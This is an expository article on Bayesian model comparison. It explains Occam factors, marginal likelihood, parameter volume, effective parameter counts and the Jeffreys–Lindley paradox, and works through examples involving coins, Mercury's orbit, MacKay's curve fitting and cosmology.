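# Model selection by parameter volume: Occam factors, Bayesian evidence and the geometry of statistical models

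## Fit, parameter counts and Bayesian evidence

Model selection means choosing between rival statistical models of the same data. For example, a physicist may have to choose between a straight line and a parabola to fit some measurements, or a geneticist may have to decide whether a sample comes from two populations or three. The more elaborate model nearly always fits the data more closely, even when the added detail corresponds to nothing real, so the choice must also take complexity into account. The traditional way to do this is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that accounts for the facts, but that advice is vague. Bayesian inference makes it quantitative, as does the principle of minimum description length, which ranks models by how briefly they allow the data to be encoded. Both measure a model's complexity as a volume, which depends on how much of the space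 of possible parameter values remains plausible given the data, and on how many of the model's distributions can be distinguished using the data.

A *parametric model* is a set of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter vector θ of d numbers. For a coin with an unknown probability of heads, d is 1, θ is that probability, and each θ between 0 and 1 gives a different distribution over sequences of tosses. The *likelihood* of θ is p(D | θ), the probability of the observed data D under the distribution at θ. For a particular sequence with k heads in N tosses, the likelihood is θ^k (1−θ)^(N−k), which is largest at the best fit θ̂ = k/N, the observed frequency of heads.

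Bayesian statistics adds a *prior*, a distribution p(θ) that says how plausible each parameter value was before the data came in. Bayes' theorem turns it into a *posterior*, the distribution after the data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The denominator p(D) is the same for every θ, so people who only want to estimate θ usually ignore it, but it is the quantity that matters for comparing models.

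### Why the best fit cannot choose

If one model contains another, as the parabolas contain the straight lines, the larger model can never fit worse, because it includes every distribution in the smaller one. With noisy data it will almost always fit a little better. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, illustrates this with an example from Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist who laid the foundations of Bayesian model comparison. Somebody measures the height of a falling ball at ten moments. The textbook law, quadratic in time, misses the points slightly because the measurements contain errors. A polynomial of degree nine passes through all ten exactly, but few people would trust it to predict an eleventh. Ranking models by best-fit likelihood would choose the polynomial every time. MacKay pointed out in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) that this procedure leads inevitably to models that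 have too many parameters and generalize poorly.

### Counting parameters

An obvious fix, used by several standard criteria, is to subtract a set amount from a model's log-likelihood for each parameter. But the number of parameters can greatly overstate or understate what the model is able to fit.

The rule that labels a point x plus or minus according to the sign of sin(ωx) has only one parameter, the frequency ω. *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*, a teaching page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, proves that this rule can reproduce any pattern of labels on any number of points, provided the points are at 2π/10, 2π/100, 2π/1000 and so on. For example, to label the first three points minus, plus, minus, ω is half of 1 + 10 + 1000, or 505.5, where 10 and 1000 are the powers of ten that belong to the minus points. The three products ωx are then 101.1π, 10.11π and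 1.011π. The sine is negative when the whole number before the decimal point is odd and positive when it is even, which gives the required labels. Each further point shifts the decimal point one place to the left, so a different digit determines each label.

The placement of the points matters, because at the equally spaced points 1, 2, 3 and 4 no frequency gives plus, plus, minus, plus. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) avoids this restriction with a slightly more complicated function, also smooth and with one parameter, that can fit any list of values at equally spaced points to any desired accuracy. The idea is to write each value as, say, eight binary digits and join all the digits into a single number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 2⁸ and dropping the whole part shifts the digits eight places and brings up the next value. A thousand data points at this accuracy need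 a parameter of about 8,000 binary digits, or about 2,400 decimal digits. The function doesn't compress the data, and Boué shows that its forecasts of a time series are worthless. Its parameter count is still 1, because the count doesn't depend on how precisely each parameter must be set.

The VC dimension, a measure from learning theory, does capture the sine rule's flexibility. It is the largest number of points on which a class of labelling rules can produce every possible labelling, and for the sine rule it is infinite. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for a general guarantee that a class's error on a large enough sample will be close to its error on new data. A one-parameter model can therefore lack a guarantee that a linear classifier with thousands of parameters has.

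The opposite failure, in which a model with many parameters behaves like a simple one, is more common in practice. A polynomial of degree fifty on the interval from −1 to 1 has fifty-one parameters, but if the prior holds every coefficient beyond the quadratic one very close to zero, it behaves like a parabola for any data one is likely to collect. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues more generally that parameter counting is a poor proxy for complexity, because a model can contain a very large set of possible functions and still strongly favour the simple ones. Rasmussen and Ghahramani had already proposed, in *Occam's Razor*, measuring the complexity of the functions a model produces rather than the complexity of its parameterisation.

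### The evidence

The Bayesian remedy is to replace the best likelihood with the average one. The *evidence* of a model M, also called its marginal likelihood, is

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ,

the probability that the model gives to the observed data when one averages over its parameters with the prior as weight. This is the neglected denominator of Bayes' theorem. The ratio of two models' evidences is the *Bayes factor*, and it converts the odds between the models before the data into the odds after:

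posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so adding a parameter can lower it even when the best fit improves. This happens when the parameter improves the fit only in a small part of its range and worsens it everywhere else. The ratio of the evidence to the best-fit likelihood is the Occam factor.

To explain why the evidence penalizes flexibility, MacKay considers data sets instead of parameters and pictures all the possible ones laid out along a line. Before the data arrive, each model assigns a probability to every data set, and these probabilities must add up to one. A simple model concentrates its probability on a narrow range of data sets, while a flexible model covers many more and so must give less to each. If the observed data fall inside the narrow range, the simple model has given them more probability and is favored, without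 anyone having built in a preference for simplicity.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, compares two models of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One adds a fixed integer to each number to get the next. The other replaces each number x with cx³ + dx² + e, where the coefficients are fractions, and it produces the sequence when the formula is −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11. Both models can fit the data perfectly, so their maximum likelihoods are equal. MacKay lets the first number and the added integer range from −50 to 50, which gives the first model an evidence of 1/101², about one in ten thousand. For the cubic, each coefficient has a numerator between −50 and 50 and a denominator between 1 and 50, and very few of the possible combinations produce the sequence. Its evidence is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², so the Bayes factor is roughly forty million to one in favor of the first model. The exact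 figure depends on the ranges MacKay chose.

Model comparison depends on prior odds as well as evidence. MacKay attributes the "Sure Thing" hypothesis to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Under this hypothesis, the data had to be exactly what they turned out to be. It assigns probability 1 to the observed data, so no model can have more evidence. The prior odds count against it, because before the data there was an equally good Sure Thing for every other possible outcome, and they must all share the prior probability given to the group.

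Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, computed the picture for a small, concrete case. Their data are plus and minus labels on a three-by-three grid of points, which allows 512 labellings. The largest of their four models is logistic regression with three parameters, in which the probability of a plus changes smoothly from 0 to 1 across a straight line in the plane. A two-parameter version forces the line through the centre of the grid, and a one-parameter version also makes it vertical. The fourth model has no parameters and gives every labelling probability 1/512.

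One labelling marks the left and middle columns plus and the right column minus. In the one-parameter model the middle column lies on the dividing line, so each of its three points gets probability one half and the likelihood cannot exceed 1/8. The three-parameter model can move the line to the right and bring the likelihood arbitrarily close to 1. The one-parameter model still has the larger evidence, because only a small share of the three-parameter model's prior is on lines that separate the middle and right columns.

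The model without parameters spreads its probability evenly over all labellings. It therefore gives more probability than the other three to labellings that no straight line can separate, and less to the tidy ones. It is the simplest of the four by parameter count, but arguably the most complex in its predictions. A different parameter-free model could instead put probability 1/8 on each of eight chosen labellings. Murray and Ghahramani conclude that "parameter counting has no real meaning". Their plot also qualifies MacKay's drawing, which arranges data sets in a single order from simple to complex. These models share no such order, because the two labellings that are most probable under the three-parameter model are among the least probable under the one- and two-parameter models.

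### A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias

Coins allow the whole calculation by hand. The first model says that the coin is fair. It has no free parameter, and it gives every sequence of N tosses the probability 2^(−N). The second says that the probability of heads is some unknown θ, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Its evidence for a sequence with k heads is the integral of θ^k (1−θ)^(N−k) over that interval, which equals

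1 / ((N+1) × C(N,k)),

where C(N,k) is the number of sequences of length N with k heads. The formula has a simple reading. Under a uniform prior all the counts from 0 to N are equally probable, so each gets 1/(N+1), and the sequences with the same count share it equally.

With 12 heads in 20 tosses, the evidence is 1/1,048,576 for the fair coin and 1/2,645,370 for the model with unknown bias. This favors the fair coin by about 2.5 to 1, although a coin with θ = 0.6 makes the sequence 1.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. With 16 heads, the evidence favors the unknown-bias model by about 10 to 1.

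| Heads in 20 tosses | Best-fitting bias against fair coin (likelihood ratio) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.7 for the fair coin |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.5 for the fair coin |
| 14 | 5.2 | 1.3 for the unknown bias |
| 16 | 47 | 10 for the unknown bias |

The fair-coin model has higher evidence for any count from 7 to 13. It assigns that range a total probability of 88%, compared with a third under the unknown-bias model.

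johnswentworth (2019), in *Very Short Introduction to Bayesian Model Comparison*, works the 16-head case and adds that ordinary coins are at least ten times more likely to be fair than biased to begin with. A Bayes factor of 10 then brings the odds to about even at best. A larger sample can still say little. In 2002 *The Guardian* reported that a Belgian one-euro coin, spun 250 times, had come up heads 140 times, and quoted a verdict of "very suspicious". Hamaker, in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the "Unfair" Euro Coin*, following an analysis by MacKay, finds that the evidence favours the fair coin by about 2 to 1.

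### Nats, bits and relative entropy

Probabilities of whole data sets are tiny and multiply, so their logarithms, which add, are easier to work with. The unit is the *nat* for natural logarithms and the *bit* for logarithms to base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence is the length in bits of the shortest message that encodes the data using the model. The fair-coin model encodes any sequence of 20 tosses in 20 bits. The model of unknown bias takes 21.3 bits for a sequence with 12 heads and 16.6 bits for one with 16.

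*Relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, applies the same scale to a pair of distributions. If p is the true distribution and q another, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln (p(x)/q(x)),

the average advantage in log-likelihood that p has over q per observation. It is zero only when the two are the same, and in general D(p‖q) differs from D(q‖p). For a coin with θ = 0.6 against a fair one it is 0.020 nats per toss. Twenty tosses give an expected advantage of 0.4 nats, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is very little to go on. Two hundred tosses would give 4 nats, or a ratio of more than 50.

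The number of parameters is not an adequate measure of a model's size, as the sine rule shows. The length of a parameter's range is also inadequate by itself, because it depends on how the model is written down. The coin's θ covers an interval of length 1, but if the same coin is described by its log-odds, ln(θ/(1−θ)), the parameter covers the whole infinite line, even though the set of distributions is the same. Equal steps in θ also don't make equal differences to the data. The relative entropy of a coin with θ = 0.51 from one with θ = 0.50 is 0.0002 nats per toss. For 0.02 against 0.01 it is 0.004, so telling those two apart takes about a twentieth as many tosses. Measuring a model's size therefore requires a unit other than length in θ.

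## The Occam factor as a ratio of parameter volumes

The Occam factor is roughly the fraction of the prior probability that lies where the likelihood is close to its maximum. This fraction does not depend on how the parameter is written. For example, if the prior on a coin's bias θ is uniform between 0 and 1, a fifth of the prior probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Rewriting θ as log-odds changes the length of the parameter's range, but the same biases still have a fifth of the prior probability.

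### Height times width

For a model with one parameter, the evidence is the area under the curve p(D | θ) p(θ), drawn as a function of θ. When the data are informative, this curve usually has a single narrow peak, at the most probable value θ_MP. The area under a peak equals the area of a rectangle with the same height and a suitable width Δθ, so

p(D) ≈ p(D | θ_MP) × p(θ_MP) Δθ.

If the prior is uniform over a range of length R, its density is 1/R everywhere in that range. The peak then coincides with the best fit θ̂, and the formula becomes

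evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (Δθ / R).

The ratio Δθ/R is the Occam factor, the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the peak is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the matching rectangle has width √(2π) σ, or about 2.5σ.

The approximation is close for the coin that came up heads 12 times in 20 tosses. The likelihood peaks at θ = 0.6 with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.110, which gives a width of 0.275. The prior range has length 1, so the approximate Occam factor is also 0.275. The exact value, the evidence divided by the best-fit likelihood, is 0.265. Letting the bias vary raises the best-fit likelihood by a factor of 1.5, so the evidence ratio is 1.5 × 0.265 = 0.40, or 2.5 to 1 in favor of the fair coin.

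MacKay suggests thinking of the model as a set of submodels. Each covers an interval of the prior range of width Δθ, narrow enough to make a definite prediction, and the data rule out all but one. The Occam factor is one divided by the number of submodels. The coin of unknown bias amounts to about four submodels after 20 tosses, and more tosses increase the number because they narrow the posterior. The evidence penalizes fine-tuning because a model that fits only when its parameter lies in a tiny part of the prior range has nearly all of its submodels ruled out. If almost any value fits, the Occam factor is close to 1 and the parameter barely lowers the evidence.

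MacKay's textbook makes the counting explicit with a picture of a tree trunk that has part of a box visible on either side. The two visible parts have the same height and colour, and there could be one box behind the tree or two. MacKay supposes that one can distinguish 20 positions, 20 widths, 20 heights and 16 colours. A single box reproduces the picture under only one setting of its four parameters, so the evidence for one box is 1/(20 × 20 × 20 × 16), or 1 in 128,000. Two boxes can reproduce the picture just as well, but only if their heights agree (a factor of 1/20) and their colours agree (1/16). Each box must also have an edge out of sight, for which MacKay allows a factor of 1/2 per box. The product of these factors is 1/1,280, so the picture favours one box by roughly 1,000 to 1. The whole difference comes from the coincidences that the two-box hypothesis requires.

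### Several parameters

With d parameters the width becomes a volume. At the peak the slope of ln[p(D | θ) p(θ)] is zero, so the leading change as one moves away from it is quadratic:

ln[p(D | θ) p(θ)] ≈ ln[p(D | θ_MP) p(θ_MP)] − ½ (θ − θ_MP)ᵀ A (θ − θ_MP).

Here A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at the peak, with the sign reversed. Taking the exponential gives a Gaussian with covariance matrix A⁻¹, and its integral over all d parameters is (2π)^(d/2) / √(det A). Therefore

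evidence ≈ p(D | θ_MP) × p(θ_MP) (2π)^(d/2) (det A)^(−1/2).

This is the Laplace approximation. It is exact when the model's predictions are linear in its parameters and both the noise and the prior are Gaussian. For most other models, its error shrinks as the data accumulate. Anyone who has fitted a model and worked out its error bars already has A, so computing the evidence takes little further work.

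The determinant includes the correlations between parameters, which a list of error bars leaves out. Suppose two parameters each have a posterior standard deviation σ and a correlation of 0.99, as the slope and intercept of a line can have when all the measurements lie far from the origin. The plausible region is then a thin sliver with area 2πσ² √(1 − 0.99²), about a seventh of what the two error bars would suggest, and the Occam factor is smaller by the same factor.

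A model may also have several peaks that differ only in the labels of its parts. MacKay notes that one must then multiply the Occam factor by the number of equivalent peaks. Yoko and Polifke (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Flame Impulse Responses*, avoid this by fixing the order of the labels. They model a flame's response to a brief disturbance in the air flow as a sum of delayed pulses, each with an amplitude, a delay and a width. Three pulses could appear in six orders that all describe the same response, so Yoko and Polifke require each delay to be longer than the one before.

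They then compare models with one to five pulses, which have between 3 and 15 parameters, on data from a simulated burner. The evidence is highest for three pulses, the number that earlier researchers had arrived at by disturbing the simulated flow in separate ways and inspecting the results. With a Gaussian prior of mean μ and covariance Σ₀, and a posterior covariance Σ, the logarithm of the Occam factor is

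−½ (θ_MP − μ)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (θ_MP − μ) − ½ ln(det Σ₀ / det Σ).

One part of this grows with the distance between the fitted parameters and the values that the prior favoured. The other measures how much the volume of plausible parameter values has contracted. Yoko and Polifke show that the contraction can also be calculated as the volume of outputs that the model could have produced under its prior, noise included, divided by the volume that the noise alone would fill. This connects the Occam factor to MacKay's picture of data sets along a line, because a model whose parameters contract a great deal could have produced many other data sets.

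### Testing whether a mean is zero

A simple example is a test of whether the mean of some measurements is zero. Suppose there are N = 100 measurements with independent Gaussian noise of known variance 1. The null model fixes the true mean at 0, while the alternative treats it as an unknown θ with a Gaussian prior centred on 0 with standard deviation τ. Suppose the measurements average 0.25. The standard error is 1/√N = 0.1, so the average lies z = 2.5 standard errors from zero.

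The best fit for the alternative is θ̂ = 0.25, which makes the data exp(z²/2) = 22.8 times as probable as the null model does. To get the evidence, note that the scatter of the measurements around their own average has the same probability under both models, and only the average itself can distinguish them. Under the null model the average has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/N. Under the alternative it is the sum of θ and the averaged noise, so its variance is τ² + 1/N. Dividing one density by the other at the observed average gives the Bayes factor for the alternative:

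Bayes factor = (1 + Nτ²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × Nτ² / (1 + Nτ²)].

For τ = 1 this is 0.0995 × 22.1, or 2.2. The Occam factor is 2.2 / 22.8 = 0.096.

Nearly all of the Occam factor is the ratio of the posterior width of θ to its prior width. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√101 = 0.0995 and the prior's is 1. The remaining factor of 0.97 comes from the best fit being a quarter of a prior standard deviation away from the centre of the prior. The spread of the data gives the same ratio of widths. Under the alternative, the average has variance 1.01 before the measurements, compared with 0.01 from noise alone, and the square root of 0.01/1.01 is also 0.0995.

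A conventional significance test would reject the null model here, with a p-value of about 0.012. The evidence ratio is only 2.2 to 1 in favour of the alternative, and it depends on τ. With τ = 1, the two models have equal evidence when the average is 2.16 standard errors from zero, and the null model is favoured when the average is closer to zero than that.

The same formula applies to explanations of Mercury's orbit. The point of the orbit nearest the sun shifts by 5,599 seconds of arc per century as seen from the earth, and in the nineteenth century Newton's theory could explain all but about 43 of them. Astronomers proposed an undiscovered planet, rings of material around the sun, a slightly flattened sun, and a law of gravitation whose exponent was not quite 2. Each proposal had an adjustable quantity that could produce almost any leftover shift. Einstein's general theory of relativity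 has no such quantity and predicts a leftover shift of 42.9 seconds of arc.

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, compare the two using the value measured in the 1920s, 41.6 with a standard error of 2. (This is the astronomer William Jefferys, not Harold Jeffreys.) They represent the adjusted Newtonian theories by a Gaussian prior on the leftover shift, with mean 0 and standard deviation 50. Such a theory can match the measurement perfectly, which makes its best fit 1.2 times as good as Einstein's, but its Occam factor is only 0.028. This is the product of 0.04, the ratio of the measurement error to the prior width, and about 0.7, which reflects the distance of 41.6 from zero. The result is 28.6 to 1 in favour of Einstein. The choice of 50 is debatable, but a prior that allowed only small shifts would have made the Newtonian theories less able to explain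 Mercury's orbit.

### The exact identity

Height times width is an approximation, but Bayes' theorem yields an exact statement of the same kind. Rearranging it gives

p(D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(θ | D),

which holds at every θ where the posterior is not zero. If one sets θ to the best fit, the last factor is the exact Occam factor, the prior density at θ̂ divided by the posterior density there. In the Gaussian-mean test these densities are 0.387 and 4.01, and their ratio is 0.096. The data have piled up probability around the best fit by a factor of about ten, and the Occam factor is the inverse of that concentration.

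Picking out a single point is somewhat arbitrary, and one can instead take logarithms and average over the whole posterior. The left side does not depend on θ, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

ln p(D) = (posterior mean of the log-likelihood) − D(posterior ‖ prior).

The last term is the relative entropy from prior to posterior, which is the information gained about the parameters from the data. Fowlie derives both forms from one formula that holds for any weighting of the parameter values. In the Gaussian-mean test, the posterior mean of the log-likelihood is 0.50 nats below its maximum and the relative entropy is 1.84 nats. Their sum is 2.34 nats, and exp(−2.34) is the same Occam factor as before.

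MacKay describes the logarithm of the Occam factor as a measure of the information gained about the parameters. By the identity, this measure slightly overstates the gain, because the Occam factor also includes the average loss of fit from not knowing the parameters exactly. This loss is about half a nat for each parameter the data determine well, which is small beside the relative entropy for a model with a few parameters and a lot of data.

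Hergt, Henrot-Versillé and colleagues (2026) use the averaged form to compare cosmological models in *Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification*. They stress that a parameter adds nothing to the relative entropy and leaves the evidence unchanged if it has no effect on the likelihood and is independent of the other parameters under the prior. Its posterior is then the same as its prior.

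This matters in cosmology because different kinds of data constrain different parameters. The cosmic microwave background constrains all six parameters of the standard cosmological model. Supernova distances do not constrain three of them, including the amount of light that scattered off free electrons after the first stars formed. If those three parameters lowered the evidence anyway, the supernova data would favour a smaller model than the microwave data, and cosmologists would face a conflict created by the statistical method.

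### Parameters that the data do not determine

The data only partly determine most parameters, and the *effective number of parameters* counts each one according to how far the data determine it. Stretching and rotating the axes can always give a Gaussian prior centred on zero the same variance, 1/α, in every direction, where α is the prior's precision. A further rotation lines the axes up with the directions in which the log-likelihood curves most and least sharply around its maximum. The curvature along axis a, written λ_a, is an eigenvalue of the data's curvature matrix and grows in proportion to N.

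Along axis a the data alone would determine θ_a with precision λ_a, and the prior alone with precision α. For Gaussians, precisions add, so the posterior variance is 1/(λ_a + α). The most probable value is the average of the best fit θ̂_a and the prior's centre, zero, weighted by their precisions:

θ_MP,a = [λ_a / (λ_a + α)] θ̂_a.

The fraction in brackets is the share of the posterior's precision that comes from the data. It is near 1 if the data speak clearly about θ_a, and near 0 if the prior holds θ_a close to zero whatever the data. The effective number of parameters is the sum of these fractions,

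γ = Σ λ_a / (λ_a + α),

which lies between 0 and d. In the same coordinates, the posterior is narrower than the prior along axis a by a factor of √(α / (λ_a + α)), and the product of these ratios over all the axes is the volume part of the Occam factor. Here are the numbers for a model with five parameters and α = 1.

| Curvature λ_a | Share determined by the data | Posterior width / prior width |
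|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| All five | γ = 2.5 | 0.020 (product) |

The two directions with the largest curvature account for a factor of 0.03, and the other three together for a factor of only 0.67. Adding a thousand more directions with curvature 0.000001 would hardly change the product. MacKay calls such directions bad parameter measurements, and directions with λ_a much larger than α good ones. More directions become good measurements as the data accumulate. With a hundred times as many observations, every λ_a in the table is a hundred times larger, and γ rises from 2.5 to 4.4.

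The quantity γ also answers a practical question, how wide the prior ought to be if nobody knows. As a function of α, the log evidence is

−(α/2) Σ θ_MP,a² − ½ Σ ln(λ_a + α) + (d/2) ln α + (terms that depend on α only through the fit).

The evidence is highest where the derivative with respect to α is zero. Changes in θ_MP contribute nothing to the derivative, because θ_MP already sits at the peak, and what remains simplifies to

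α Σ θ_MP,a² = γ.

The most probable prior variance, 1/α, is therefore the sum of the squared fitted parameters divided by γ. This is how one would estimate a population's variance from a sample, except that the sample size is γ instead of d, because parameters that the prior holds near zero do not count as observations of how large parameters tend to be.

The noise estimate needs a similar correction. A model fitted to noisy data also fits some of the noise. On average, this lowers the sum of squared residuals by one noise variance for each parameter that the data determine well, so the residuals understate the noise. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by N − d instead of N. The evidence calculation gives N − γ, because the parameters that the prior determines do not fit any of the noise. Yoko and Polifke use this estimate for their flame. They point out that a model with as many free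 parameters as data points would fit perfectly and, without a correction, imply that there was no noise.

γ also appears in work that started from other assumptions. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay notes that γ replaces the number of parameters in John Moody's estimate of a network's error on new data, and that it is identical to an "effective" VC dimension that Isabelle Guyon and colleagues used for classifiers. Hergt and colleagues instead measure a model's flexibility as twice the variance of the log-likelihood over the posterior, which requires only posterior samples and no curvature matrix. In the Gaussian-mean test, their measure is 0.98 and γ is 0.99. The two agree closely for directions that the data determine almost completely or not at all, and can differ for those in between.

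### MacKay's interpolation experiment

MacKay tested the method by fitting curves to noisy points. The first data set, X, has 37 unevenly spaced points from a function whose slope changes abruptly in places. The second, Y, comes from a much smoother function. All the models except small neural networks represent the curve as a weighted sum of fixed functions, with a Gaussian prior on the weights. For every model, MacKay found the most probable value of the prior precision α and included the uncertainty about it in the evidence. He set the noise level to its true value throughout.

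The Legendre polynomials are a standard set of polynomials of increasing degree. The radial basis functions are identical, equally spaced bumps with either a Gaussian shape or a Cauchy shape, which has longer tails. The splines are sums of sines and cosines in which the prior precision on frequency h is proportional to h^p, so a larger p means a stronger expectation of smoothness. Setting p = 4 gives the cubic spline. The Hermite functions are polynomials multiplied by a bell curve. The table gives the highest log evidence for each model, in nats.

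| Model | Data set X | Data set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Legendre polynomials | −47 (38 terms) | 23.8 (11 terms) |
| Gaussian radial basis functions | −28.8 | 27.1 |
| Cauchy radial basis functions | −18.9 | 25.7 |
| Splines, p = 2 | −9.5 | 8.2 |
| Splines, p = 3 | −5.6 | 19.8 |
| Splines, p = 4 | −13.2 | 22.1 |
| Splines, p = 5 | −24.9 | 21.8 |
| Splines, p = 6 | −35.8 | 20.4 |
| Hermite functions | −66 (18 terms) | 42.2 (3 terms) |
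| Neural networks | −12.6 (25 parameters) | 25.7 (19 parameters) |

Some of the log evidences are positive because the data are continuous, so the evidence is a probability density and can exceed 1. Only differences within a column are meaningful.

Adding terms to the Legendre polynomial raises the evidence steeply at first and then lowers it gently. The rise is steep because a model that is too simple misfits all the data points, and the penalty for that grows in proportion to their number, N. Past the peak, each extra term adds only its own Occam factor, whose logarithm grows far more slowly with N. On data set Y the evidence peaks at 11 terms, so it does not always favour the largest polynomial that the data allow. On data set X it peaks at 38 terms, although there are only 37 points. MacKay attributes this to polynomials being a poor model of X, which is consistent with the low log evidence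 of −47.

With radial basis functions, by contrast, once there are enough bumps to cover the range, adding more does not systematically change the evidence, whether there are 60 or 140. A curve made of bumps of a given width cannot wiggle faster than the bumps do, however densely they are packed, so the additional weights do not let the model make significant new predictions. The width of the bumps does affect what the model can predict, so MacKay includes an Occam factor for it. The prior on that width is a matter of judgment, and MacKay puts the resulting uncertainty at about 1 nat.

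For splines with p = 0 or 1, extra frequencies lower the evidence, as with the polynomials. For p = 3, 4 or 6 they do not, and p = 2 is a borderline case. The difference comes from the effective number of parameters, γ. At p = 4 the prior variance of the tenth frequency is 10,000 times smaller than that of the first, so the data cannot shift its weight, and the higher frequencies add almost nothing to γ. A model can therefore have infinitely many parameters and still have a finite Occam factor. The most probable spline for the jagged data set X has p = 3, and the best values for the smooth data set Y are higher, at p = 4 and 5, as one would expect.

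The penalty depends on the prior as well as on the set of curves a model can produce. MacKay also tried ordinary Hermite polynomials, without the bell curve. With the same number of terms, they can produce exactly the same curves as the Legendre polynomials, since both sets span all polynomials up to a given degree. Yet the Occam penalties were far heavier and the evidence was substantially lower. Only the prior over curves had changed, because equal prior widths for the Hermite coefficients amount to very unequal widths for the Legendre coefficients.

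Data set Y came from a Hermite function with three coefficients, and the log evidence for that model is 15 nats higher than for the next best, odds of more than a million to one. The same family was the worst on data set X. MacKay also proves that no other fixed model has higher log evidence on average than the true one. If one generates many data sets from one model, with parameters drawn from its prior, the mean difference between its log evidence and that of any other fixed model is the relative entropy between their distributions over data sets, which is never negative. The evidence from a single data set can still be misleading. It can also mislead when the true parameter value is very untypical of the prior, though more data usually correct this.

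### The history of the automatic razor

In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys put Occam's razor into Bayesian inference by proposing that simpler laws be given a higher prior probability. For laws expressed as differential equations, they suggested a way of counting the parameters. Jeffreys's *Theory of Probability* (1939) added significance tests that favor the simpler law unless an extra parameter makes the predictions considerably more accurate. These tests already contain the effect that the Occam factor describes. According to Jefferys and Berger, Jeffreys never explicitly stated that the result was a form of the razor, although he seems to have been aware of it.

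E. T. Jaynes did so in 1979, in a review of a book on Bayesian philosophy of science. Adrian Smith and David Spiegelhalter independently reached the same conclusion in 1980 and described the Bayes factor as a "fully automatic Occam's Razor". In 1988 the Cambridge physicist Stephen Gull split the evidence into the best-fit likelihood and an Occam factor. MacKay credits the wider framework, including the effective number of parameters, to Gull and John Skilling, and applied it to neural networks.

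The razor does not depend on prior odds that favor the simpler law, but Jefferys and Berger point out that it is not fully automatic, because one still has to specify what effects the more complex law might have had on the data. They did this for the adjusted Newtonian theories by assigning a spread of 50 seconds of arc. Jaynes had already warned that it is easy to invent cases in which Bayes' theorem contradicts Ockham. Fowlie quotes him as saying, "Our conclusions depend crucially on the prior information".

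## How the width of the prior changes the verdict

The test of whether a mean is zero gave the unknown mean a prior with standard deviation τ = 1, a value the data did not determine. If we set τ = 10 instead and keep the same 100 measurements, with their average of 0.25, the data are still 22.8 times as probable under the best-fitting mean as under the null model. The posterior mean moves only from 0.2475 to 0.2500, and the posterior standard deviation from 0.0995 to 0.1000. But the prior is ten times as wide, so the Occam factor falls from 0.096 to 0.010, and the Bayes factor for an effect falls from 2.2 to 0.23, which is 4.4 to 1 in favour of the null.

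| Prior width τ | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.23 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.023 |

At the top of the table, the alternative allows only tiny effects, so it makes nearly the same predictions as the null and the data cannot distinguish them. The Bayes factor in favor of the alternative is largest when τ is about the size of the observed effect. Past that point, it soon falls by a factor of ten for each tenfold widening of the prior.

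In the formula for this test, τ and N appear only as Nτ², so collecting a hundred times as much data has the same effect as making the prior ten times wider. With τ = 1 and N = 10,000, an average that is again 2.5 standard errors from zero gives the same Bayes factor of 0.23. The two-sided p-value is 0.012 in all these cases, because it depends only on the number of standard errors.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

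Harold Jeffreys had noticed that significance tests and Bayes factors disagree in large samples, and Dennis Lindley made this famous in his 1957 paper *A Statistical Paradox*. In Lindley's version, if the null has a fixed, nonzero prior probability, there is always a sample size at which a result just significant at the 5% level leaves the null with a posterior probability of 95%. In the Gaussian test, with τ = 1 and even prior odds, that sample size is about 17,000.

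Despite the paradox, Bayes factors still detect real effects when there is a lot of data. If the true mean were 0.25, then 10,000 measurements would put the average about 25 standard errors from zero, and the evidence for an effect would be overwhelming. If the average instead stays 2.5 standard errors from zero as N grows, it must be shrinking, here from 0.25 to 0.025. Under the alternative with τ = 1, a true mean that close to zero had a prior probability of only 2%. Under the null, the average should fall within a few hundredths of zero, and the observed average has a probability density of 1.75, against 0.40 under the alternative.

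In a comment on Lindley's paper the same year, M. S. Bartlett pointed out how much the result depends on the range of the prior. As τ goes to infinity the Bayes factor goes to zero, so for any fixed data it favours the null if the prior is wide enough. This matters in practice because people who only want to estimate a parameter often give it a flat prior over the whole real line. Such a prior is "improper" because it doesn't integrate to one, and we can multiply it by any constant. The constant cancels out of the posterior but stays in the evidence, so a Bayes factor computed this way can take any positive value. The constant does cancel out of the Bayes factor if both models share the parameter and it has the same meaning in each.

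Lindley argued that a significance level is not a fixed measure of evidence. A 5% result can count against the null in a small sample and in its favour in a very large one, so the threshold should depend on the sample size. Aris Spanos, a frequentist critic, agreed in *Who Should Be Afraid of the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox?* (2013) that a rejection in a huge sample may indicate only a trivial discrepancy. But he argued that using the Bayes factor leads to the opposite error. It favours the null because the diffuse alternative predicted the data badly, even though particular values of the mean, such as 0.025, explain the data far better than zero does.

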